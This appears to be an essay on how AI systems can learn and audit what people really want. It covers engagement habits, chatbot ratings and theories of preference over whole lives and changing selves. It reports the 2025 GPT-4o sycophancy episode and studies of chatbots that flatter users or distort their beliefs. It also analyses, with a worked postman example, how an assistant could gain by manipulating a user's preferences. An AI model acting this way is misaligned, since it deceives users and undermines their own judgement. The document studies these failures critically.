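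Habit makes return visits harder to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so the number of people who come back should be a better guide to value than how long they stay. But if people open an app today partly because they opened it yesterday, coming back is weaker evidence that they endorse it.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they observed, because in their model giving in to temptation also strengthens the habit and so increases later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, so the observed 22 minutes is safer to quote. The participants had all responded to advertisements on Facebook or Instagram early in the coronavirus pandemic. Brookings' *Digital addiction*,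 a 2026 policy brief by the same economists, also gives a figure of about a third, but it relies on the same experiment.

Both the limits and the payments brought people's screen time closer to their ideal, and people reported using their phones less mindlessly. The payments also improved concentration, but neither happiness nor life satisfaction changed clearly. An auditor who measured only happiness would have missed a change that people wanted.

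### Assistants that flatter

Chatbot makers collect ratings as well as behaviour, but ratings can also differ from what people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who clicks a thumbs-up a second after reading a compliment has had little time to think about it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

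Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it went with the favourable results. The company later called this the wrong decision. User approval had contributed both to the model's sycophancy during training and to OpenAI's decision to release the update.

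Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

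The experiments didn't test whether these participants would still have stood by their ratings if someone had explained the effect to them. The results do show that people can rate advice highly and be willing to return even when the advice leaves them worse at settling a quarrel.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make their value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which involved distorted beliefs, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. But users rated conversations with these risks more favourably than others.

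The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on what Claude said. People who had adopted its value judgements or sent messages it had written for them gave lower ratings than usual, and some expressed regret. People who had acted on false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly, presumably because they still held the beliefs. Waiting for consequences can therefore reveal some choices that people disown, but not mistakes they haven't discovered. The researchers saw only what people typed, so they may have missed harm and regret that occurred elsewhere.

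### Rules about what a user would endorse

Developers have started to write rules for these cases. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. But if the person has said that they want to improve their programming, Claude should take that into account. The constitution also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

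OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, deals more with particular behaviour. Under the 2025 version, models should not change the facts in an answer to suit how a question is phrased, and should act as a firm sounding board when people ask for criticism. In a separate statement in August 2025, OpenAI said that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return each day, week or month.

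OpenAI's rules are easier to test than Anthropic's, because an auditor can ask the same factual question in a hopeful tone and a sceptical one and compare the answers. Anthropic's rule comes closer to what matters, but an auditor can't observe what someone would endorse on reflection if they never reflect. The model has to predict this, and it may predict that users endorse whatever its trainers approved of. To check the rule, Anthropic would have to ask users, perhaps a month later, whether they are glad that Claude wrote the code for them. OpenAI's interest in return visits needs a similar check, because habit and flattery can both bring people back.

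### Ways of asking people

Surveys are the simplest method. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict answers to survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. The platforms need predictions because people answer so few surveys. Kleinberg and colleagues say survey data is several orders of magnitude scarcer than behavioural data.

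An audit needs far fewer answers than training does. If each participant rates one item from one of two feeds, about 480 people per feed would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for political tweets. Detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 4,400 people per feed, still a tiny number for a large platform.

Collecting more survey answers doesn't help if the people who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose that half of a platform's users regret their time there, and that 4 per cent of them answer a survey, compared with 10 per cent of the satisfied users. The survey would show 71 per cent satisfied. People who have quit won't see the survey, although they may have the strongest complaints. A platform could reduce this bias by paying a random sample to respond and by contacting people who have left.

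People may also answer surveys in ways that make them look good. Someone may say they want more science programmes because it sounds better than wanting more celebrity gossip. Anonymity helps, but people can also want to look good to themselves.

Delayed ratings give people time to see how things turned out. A man who let a chatbot write an angry letter to his sister can judge it better after she has replied. But he may blame good advice for bad luck, or forget what part the chatbot played. If the chatbot has changed what he cares about in the meantime, he may also approve of a change he would once have rejected. Asking both at the time and later is better than asking once, because a drop from the first rating to the second is itself a warning.

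People use controls such as a "Show less" button only when they feel strongly enough to act, so each press is informative but presses are rare. Milli and colleagues also cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they wanted even with controls available. A press also doesn't indicate why someone pressed the button. The woman who wants calm music at work might press it for her favourite singer while working, then be annoyed when his songs don't appear on Saturday.

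Dialogue can uncover these reasons. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that shows people examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks what they think of each. It also guesses the reasons for their judgements and suggests other things they might consider. A language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how they would judge new examples.

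In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their judgements with 68 per cent accuracy, adjusted so that guessing would score 50 per cent. A similar system without the reflective dialogue scored 59 per cent. In the second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to get hurt, and the system scored 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it. An ordinary neural network scored 79 per cent on the car cases after training on 30 of each person's own judgements, but only 59 per cent on respect. Dialogue seems most useful when people have different ideas and little time to label examples, although the conversations took more than 15 minutes on average.

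The suggestions also changed some participants' minds. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because people often work out what they prefer only when a new situation makes them think about it. But it complicates the test. Participants labelled the examples after the dialogue, so the system may have scored better partly because it had shaped the answers it was predicting. An auditor could check by having half the participants label examples before they talk to the system, and by giving different people different suggestions. If their definitions of respect follow the suggestions, the system is shaping their preferences as well as learning them.

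### Whether people's answers can be trusted

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their answers to questions. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, answers may not predict behaviour, and participants may say whatever they think the researchers want to hear. Choices had an advantage over written instructions in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, but it matters less here because people can say whether they want more tweets like the one they are shown without having to describe anything.

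Some people's actions also suggest that their answers are sincere. In the phone experiment, people who reported more symptoms of addiction and more desire to cut down also tended to value the limits more and to use them. Someone who only wanted to sound disciplined would have no reason to give up money for a limit, or to put up with it for 12 weeks without being paid to.

Comparing two systems can remove some of the errors that affect a single score. Someone who tells every survey that she is delighted will say so about both feeds, so the difference between them will be unaffected. The error doesn't cancel out when people are embarrassed by something that one feed contains more of. Participants in the Twitter audit might have rejected angry political tweets to seem civil. But the tweets they asked for included about as many attacks on the other side as the algorithm's feed did, and people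 who wanted to look civil would surely have rejected those as well.

Survey answers can also predict behaviour, if the auditor looks beyond the next click. The experts at the platforms' workshop agreed that using these answers in ranking can keep more people on a platform over time. Habit may contribute to this retention, so it doesn't prove that users endorse what they see, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that their answers are meaningless.

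Unstable answers are a more serious problem, since asking more people won't settle what one person thinks. An auditor should ask the same people the same questions on different days and in a different order, and report how often they contradict themselves. Some contradictions will come from careless clicks, but others will come from people who haven't made up their minds, and a system shouldn't average those people's answers into a preference they don't have.

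## Modelling preferences over whole possible lives

People can say whether they want more tweets like the one they have just read, but they can't try out a career or a marriage in the same way, because they live only one of the lives open to them. Russell nevertheless defines preferences over whole future lives. In *Human Compatible*, he asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life they might lead, in so much detail that watching is like living it. He thinks an adult could then say which life they preferred, or that they didn't mind which they had.

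Russell accepts that nobody could ever compare films of whole possible lives. He uses the films to explain what a preference is, because the choices people actually face are too vague. A careers adviser who asks a school-leaver to choose between "librarian" and "coal miner" is asking her to compare two enormous collections of possible lives, including some in which the mine closes within a year. Her answer depends on guesses about the mine, coal dust and how much she would like each job, so Russell regards it as evidence of her preferences rather than the preferences themselves.

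He adds in a note that the comparison assumes she would act optimally whichever job she took, which few people would do. If the man who files his tax return late is thinking of working for himself, his assistant should show him the film of the self-employed life he would actually lead, which probably has more late fees, rather than the best one open to him, in which he keeps perfect accounts.

Whole lives include things that a list of results leaves out, such as how someone reached a goal. Russell gives the example of a climber who wants to get to the top of Everest but would not want a machine to carry her there. More generally, he notes that someone can prefer success to failure and still prefer failure to succeeding with a machine's help. In that case, the machine should not help. It might be able to help without their noticing, but they may have preferences about that too.

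### A million lives and twenty numbers

Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to move to the town where her sister lives. Her assistant describes her possible futures with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether she marries and whether she lives near her sister. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lives. If the assistant ranked them all by asking her to compare two at a time, even the most efficient sorting method could need more than 19 million questions. Answering one a minute, day and night, would take her about 37 years.

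The usual shortcut is an additive model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features a life has. It needs only 20 numbers, but it assumes that each feature is worth the same whatever else happens. The nurse has quarrelled with her sister, so living nearby might be worth 4 to her if they make up and −3 if they don't, and a single weight can't represent both values. The assistant can fix this by adding a number for each pair of features, which takes another 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 numbers.

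Neither model captures the order of events. A life in which the sisters are close for twenty years and then fall out can have the same features as one in which they fall out first and are then close for twenty years. Adding a feature for each pair of events, to record which came first, would take another 190 numbers, making 400 in all, and would still miss patterns that involve three or more events.

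Many AI systems have a related problem because they score a life by adding up a reward for each period. Russell traces this to an assumption called stationarity, under which someone who prefers one of two futures that start with the same event will still prefer it after that event. In the strict form that justifies adding up rewards, what has already happened cannot change how a person ranks what is left. Designers often discount later rewards too. The two lives below are scored by decade, with each decade counting 0.9 times as much as the one before.

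| Life | Rewards by decade | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 16.3 |
| Declines | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 18.1 |

Someone who wants her life to get better would choose the first life, even though the two have the same plain sum and the second has the higher discounted sum. Russell points out that rational people don't have to satisfy stationarity, so the fault is in the model.

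A model of preferences over whole lives may need more than the order of good and bad years. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces and marries someone else, while the other's marriage recovers. The first may see the bad years as wasted and the second may see them as the foundation of their later happiness, although both had the same sequence of bad and good years.

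Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list some technical alternatives, including reward machines, which keep a short record of what has happened and adjust the rewards based on it. A reward machine could give a visit to the sister 2 points in an ordinary year and 10 if it ends the quarrel, but only if someone knew in advance that quarrels were worth recording.

### Lives that a person can't rank

A utility function can rank a finite set of lives by a person's preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two lives, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. To rank gambles between lives by their expected utility, the preferences must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if someone prefers life A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to them as B. Independence requires that mixing the same chance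 of a third life into two gambles doesn't change which one they prefer.

Russell's film comparison requires complete preferences, since the viewer has to state a preference or express indifference. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that sometimes neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either. One of his examples was a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose a woman can't rank these two. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law should make her prefer law. But she may still be unable to choose, even though she prefers the better-paid law job to the worse-paid one.

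Giving each life a single number can't represent this. If law and the clarinet score the same, the pay rise must put law ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention giving each life a range or a list of numbers instead. Ranges don't quite work here, because the ranges for the two law jobs would probably overlap, and a model that ranks lives only when their ranges are separate would then not rank the better-paid job higher. A list does work. For example, law could score 8 for security and 3 for music, the better-paid law job 8.2 and 3, and the clarinet 3 and 9. A model that ranks one life above another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none would rank the better-paid law job above the other and leave the clarinet unranked against both.

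An assistant still has to be careful with unranked lives. If it assumes she won't mind a swap whenever she has no preference, it could move her from the better-paid law job to the clarinet, and then to the worse-paid law job. She wouldn't object to either swap, but she would end up with something plainly worse than she started with. The assistant can prevent this by remembering what she has already given up.

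The assistant should also check whether she just needs more information. Russell compares some indecision to looking at two Go positions, where one may be better but the player can't work out which. More thought could settle that, and talking to a few working clarinettists might settle her choice of career. If it doesn't, the assistant should stop looking for a hidden ranking. Russell says his claim about the films is perhaps stronger than he needs, since to prevent catastrophe it would be enough for adults to recognise a catastrophic life when they saw one in detail.

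### Living through it and looking back

Another difficulty with the films is that people judge an experience differently afterwards from how they felt during it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

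The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, but 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose it. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 did. These are clear majorities, but not the "great majority" that Russell reports. The choice seems to have depended on the improvement at the end. In the first experiment, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

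Kahneman and his collaborators had found the same pattern in an earlier study. People read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode was. They judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8 and 4 to be much less unpleasant than one rated 2, 5 and 8. The ratings add up to 19 for the longer episode and 15 for the shorter one. Averaging only the worst and last ratings gives 6 and 8, which matches how people ranked the two.

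The researchers also studied patients having colonoscopies, which lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and asked them to rate their pain every minute. Patients' pain at its worst and at the end predicted how they judged the procedure, both straight afterwards and a month later, but the procedure's length made no significant difference. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman also ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, published in 2003, in which doctors extended the procedure for half of them with a short, less painful period at the end. Those patients remembered the procedure as slightly less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 out of 10 on average compared with 4.9, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another.

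Kahneman later described this as a conflict between an experiencing self, who lives through each moment, and a remembering self, who looks back and makes the decisions. The argument for favouring the experiencing self is that adding pain can't make an episode better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) think this rule has the force of logic. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and doubt that any student would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel.

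Russell replies that people need not value their lives by adding up the pleasure of each moment. Someone might prefer five days with pleasures of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five days of 10 each, even though the totals are 40 and 50. The memory of a wedding day can also help someone endure years of drudgery, and the remembering self is the better judge of what will be worth remembering.

This is a good defence of the wedding, but it doesn't fit the cold-water experiment. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and on average they wrongly said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. An assistant could tell such a person what their ratings showed and ask again. If they still want the longer trial, the choice is theirs. Kahneman and colleagues argue that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but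 that patients who had experienced both procedures would generally choose the longer one. They doubt that there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

Russell's device gives the decision to the remembering self, because the viewer judges both lives after the films end. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short film clips, some pleasant and some horrible, in two versions, one three times as long as the other. Length had no separate effect on how people rated the clips afterwards. In a 2001 study by Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, participants thought a fictional woman's very happy life was less desirable with five extra years that were pleasant but not as good as the rest. Someone comparing two films of their own future might likewise give too little weight to twenty extra years.

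### Choices that people can't value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices people can't imagine the possible lives they are choosing between. Her main example is having a first child. The standard way of choosing requires people to estimate how good each outcome would be for them. How good it would be to have a child depends largely on what it would be like, and Paul thinks nobody can know that before becoming a parent. Parenthood may also change what a person cares about. She concludes that people can't make this choice rationally by imagining each future and picking the one they would like better.

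Both Paul and Russell use the durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, as a small example of an experience that people can't judge in advance. Russell hadn't tried one when he wrote his book and didn't know whether he would like it. But he thinks a machine might be able to predict this, for instance from his genes.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a similar reply to Paul. If a woman doesn't know how much she would value parenthood, she can assign probabilities to the possibilities, as she would with any other uncertainty. Suppose she learns from people like her that she has a 0.7 chance of valuing it at 10 and a 0.3 chance of valuing it at −4. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, which she can compare with her estimate for a life without children. Other critics point out that people have children for reasons that don't depend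 on what parenthood feels like, such as wanting to carry on a family.

Paul answers that someone who relies on statistics about other people is no longer choosing by her own understanding of her future. Paul suggests that people could instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. Pettigrew's argument that the choice can be rational is stronger, since people sensibly rely on others' experience all the time. But Paul's objection matters for an AI assistant that offers advice. A figure like 5.8 describes people who resemble the woman, so the assistant shouldn't present it as what she wants. The figure also doesn't show how to weigh her current preferences against those she might have as a mother.

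Watching the films wouldn't necessarily help. She would have missed much of what motherhood is like if forty years of virtual motherhood left her unchanged, but if it changed her as real motherhood would, she would no longer be the person who had to decide by the time she gave her verdict.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Several philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person by imagining an adviser who is the same person but better informed. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

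Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) has the clearest example. Lonnie is ill on a trip abroad and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are what is good for him. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the real Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two need different things. The real Lonnie might need a guidebook, for example, which someone who knew everything would not.

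The theory works well for a choice about one glass of milk. To compare whole lives, the adviser would have to know what each was like, and David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one could. The experience of growing up in an Amish community depends partly on not knowing other ways of life at first hand, so an adviser who already knew them couldn't have it. The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But he might prefer one life while living it and another afterwards, and Sobel sees no reason to expect that recovering all the memories at once would lead him to a single reliable judgement.

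Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people experience a life through their own temperament and abilities. A shy person and a reckless one would experience the same voyage differently, and an adviser who could appreciate it as both do would hardly be a version of either. She also asked why anyone should defer to someone so unlike themselves. Velleman had objected to Brandt's theory in 1988 because the same facts can be presented vividly in more than one way. A smoker who reads a table of death rates may end up with different desires from one who sees photographs of diseased lungs, and the facts don't determine which presentation is right.

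These objections are very strong against an adviser who must rank every possible life, but much weaker against one who compares two nearby options, as Lonnie's does. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, but not what it would be like to be Amish.

### Having a machine work out the advice

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful machine should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He intended the machine to act for all of humanity, so it would also have to combine what different people want, but he begins with the case of one person.

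Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is to take box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A harder case is Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but he is rationalising his hatred, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the machine predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

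The proposal resembles ideal-adviser theories and faces the same objections, but Yudkowsky names some of the ways it can fail. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are, *muddle* is how far they contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. If living lives in a different order gave Sobel's adviser different preferences, Yudkowsky would call that spread, and if Rosati's adviser were too strange to understand, he would call that distance. When spread and muddle get too high, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

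He also wants distant wishes to count more as reasons against an action than as reasons for one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. That is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecake, but it may not be a reason to fill people's lives with it.

The greatest weakness is that Yudkowsky doesn't say how to do the extrapolation. He described the central step as "something complicated" and warned that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. It is also hard to tell when extrapolation stops revealing a person's wishes and starts replacing them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge simulated grid of cells will eventually go blank. With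 enough schooling, the hunter-gatherer might come to care about the grid too, but that would hardly show that he had wanted to study it all along.

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson discussed a version for one person and suggested treating the differently informed selves as members of a parliament. No single mind would then have to hold every life, but someone would still have to decide which selves to include.

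Russell thinks Yudkowsky's idea broadly resembles his own first principle. But a household assistant can't model anybody's mind in the detail Yudkowsky imagines, so Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary friends suits it better. He says a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily agree to once it was explained, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He makes an exception for a genie that can grant a catastrophic wish, which shouldn't obey just because Fred insists. An assistant could follow both rules by telling Fred about the diamond and refusing to help him kill Steve.

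### What a designer can do now

An assistant can help the nurse decide whether to move without ranking a million lives. If moving would affect only five of the 20 features, there are 32 combinations to consider, and a model with pairwise interactions needs 15 numbers instead of 210. She could answer enough questions in an evening to estimate them. The assistant should ask about combinations, such as living near her sister while they are still not speaking, and about the order in which she hopes things will happen. It should also ask what she would miss most if she left, in case it is something outside the 20 features, such as a choir.

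The model should give ranges rather than single figures, and the assistant can use the ranges to decide what to ask next. Living near her sister is worth between −3 and 4, depending on whether they make up after their quarrel. If everything else about the move is worth 1, the total is between −2 and 5, so the decision depends on how likely they are to make up. The assistant should ask about that before it asks about house prices. If everything else were worth 5, the move would be a good idea whether or not they made up.

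Sometimes she won't know the answer, and trying something out is better than asking. Russell expects machines to propose trial runs. Suppose she has a 0.6 chance of loving the town, worth 10, and a 0.4 chance of hating it, worth −10. Moving straight away has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Suppose instead that she rents a room there for three months, which lowers her utility by 1, finds out for certain and stays only if she loves it. Her expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Even if the trial gave her the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, it would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 3, still better than moving at once. She should keep notes while she is there, because a lovely last weekend could make her remember the other twelve as better than they were.

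She can't try out having a child in this way. The assistant can find accounts by parents and by people without children, including some who regret their choice, and tell her how closely their circumstances match hers. It can also help with the parts she can predict, such as money and childcare. If she asks what she would feel as a mother, it should say it doesn't know.

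## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

People's preferences can change with motherhood, age, illness, a new job and sometimes the software they use, so even a perfect model of someone's present preferences can soon be out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists preference change among the open problems for Russell's approach and divides it in two. The first problem is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change. The second is how to make sure that machines have no incentive to change people's preferences just to make them easier to satisfy.

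### Learning, growth, deprivation and influence

A man who drives to work because he thinks it is quicker may switch to the train after timing both journeys. He always wanted the quicker journey, so his utilities for the possible outcomes stay the same. Only his beliefs change, and each new fact helps him choose in line with those utilities. Change through learning is the only kind that fits the idea of one fixed set of preferences for a machine to discover.

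Growth changes preferences in a different way. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician so that she could express emotions she couldn't put into words, but then lost interest and decided to study particle physics. She hadn't learned a new fact about music. A perfectly accurate model of her preferences before the change would therefore differ from a perfectly accurate model after it.

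We could treat growth as learning if we assumed that some pursuits are objectively more valuable than others and that Blandine had revised her estimates of their value, but Pettigrew finds that assumption implausibly strong. He does think some apparent changes in values are lapses. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is tempted to call a priest to his deathbed. In Pettigrew's view, Bill still has his old values, but terror is stopping him from acting on them. Brenda, who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and calls a priest after a car accident, has really changed.

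People can also adapt to deprivation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examines how people stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to or noticing. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such adaptation makes satisfaction a poor guide to how well people's lives are going. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although widows were an especially deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to question it.

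Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the country, should still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. The fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted to what she can do, and it would be insulting to tell her she doesn't really love it.

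Finally, a system can change its users' preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that after choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. Even a system that only asks people to compare options may therefore alter the preferences it is trying to measure.

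A record of someone's answers doesn't show why the answers changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds signs that moral preferences change for a variety of reasons, and argues that the right technical response depends on the reason. If a person has reconsidered, the system could give their answers different weights. If the answers vary at random, it should use a method that tolerates noise. A designer who doesn't know the reason could treat a changed preference as an error.

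### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self should use its own beliefs about the world, because all the selves want those beliefs to be true. But the other selves could fairly complain if it used only its own utilities, so Pettigrew takes a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves.

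Suppose a village postman could move to Spain and run a bar with his brother. He values his quiet life at 5 and the new life at 2. As he gets older, he will come to value the quiet life at 3 and the new life at 9, whether or not he moves. If *w* is the weight of his present self, and we leave his past selves out, then

quiet life = 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w

new life = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

The new life wins if *w* is below two-thirds. With equal weights, for example, it wins by 5.5 to 4.

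The answer changes if he would gain these new values only by moving. Pettigrew scores each possible life by the values of the selves who would exist in it. If the postman stayed, his later self would still value the quiet life at 5, so that life would score 5 whatever the weights. The new life would score higher only if *w*, the weight on his present self, were below four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent. At 60 per cent, he should go if his values are going to change anyway, but stay if the move would cause the change.

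A lot therefore depends on the weight each self gets. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that the present self should normally give every other self some weight, because they all belong to the same person. It may have to give more to a later self who will bear most of the consequences. It may give less to a self whose outlook feels alien, and none to one whose values it finds morally abhorrent.

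Past selves can have a claim too. Blandine gave up time with her friends to practise her instruments and study, which helped her get a place to study physics. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably take those wishes into account after her grandmother's death, and Pettigrew thinks Blandine owes something similar to the past selves who practised.

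These are sensible reasons, but the postman can't tell from them whether his present self's weight should be 50 per cent or 70 per cent. The comparison also assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale. Doubling both of the later self's numbers would leave that self's preferences the same, but would raise the first threshold from two-thirds to four-fifths.

An option's score can also depend on how much detail the outcomes include. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the outcome is described only as becoming her parent, adoption scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the description also includes whether Sophie turns out to be introverted or extroverted, adoption scores 0, because the parent's values and beliefs will change together as they get to know her. Pettigrew proposes specifying everything that any of the person's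 possible selves would care about. This solves the problem for the theory, but no assistant could be sure that it had specified everything.

A designer who builds in a weight therefore makes a normative assumption. The assistant would do better to tell the postman that his decision depends on how much he cares about the man he may become. Pettigrew thinks that what people say and choose can reveal the weights they use, although many people have never settled on any.

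### When the assistant can cause the change

Pettigrew's theory is about people making choices for themselves. Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when a machine makes choices that affect someone's preferences.

Reinforcement learning usually represents a problem as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

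T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

so an action can change both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function, and two of these can score the same event differently. The model calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

Suppose the postman will keep his present values unless his assistant influences him. The assistant could bring up Spain whenever he feels lonely until he values the two lives at 3 and 9.

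| What the assistant does | Score from his present self | Score from his self at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him as he is, in the village | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves him as he is, in Spain | 2 | 2 |
| Changes him but keeps him in the village | 5 | 3 |
| Changes him and moves him to Spain | 2 | 9 |

An assistant that aims to satisfy his present self will keep him in the village. It has no reason to avoid changing his preferences, since the first and third rows both score 5, even though the third leaves him less satisfied by his later standards. An assistant that aims to satisfy his later self will change his preferences and move him to Spain. If it could persuade him to value the village at 12, it would do that instead and save the cost of the flight.

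Adding up his satisfaction year by year doesn't remove the incentive. If the first year in Spain scores 2 and every later year scores 9, two years there score 11, compared with 10 in the village. An assistant that looks only one year ahead will leave him alone, but one that looks two years ahead will try to change him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that influence becomes worthwhile for a system that plans far enough ahead if the changed person's average reward is higher. Looking only one step ahead is also risky, because the system will miss later losses, such as the user trust it can lose by winning a click with clickbait.

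Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts.

| Aim | Whose judgement counts | The postman | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His self at each moment | Changed and moved, if the assistant plans far enough ahead | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | His self at the end | Changed and moved | Ignores all his earlier selves |
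| Initial reward | His self at the start | Stays | Can hold him to values he would outgrow |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have been without the assistant | Stays | Can't aim to improve on the way he would have developed |
| Constrained real-time reward | His self at each moment, with no change to how his preferences develop | Stays | Often allows very little |
| Myopic reward | His self now, for the next step only | Stays | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
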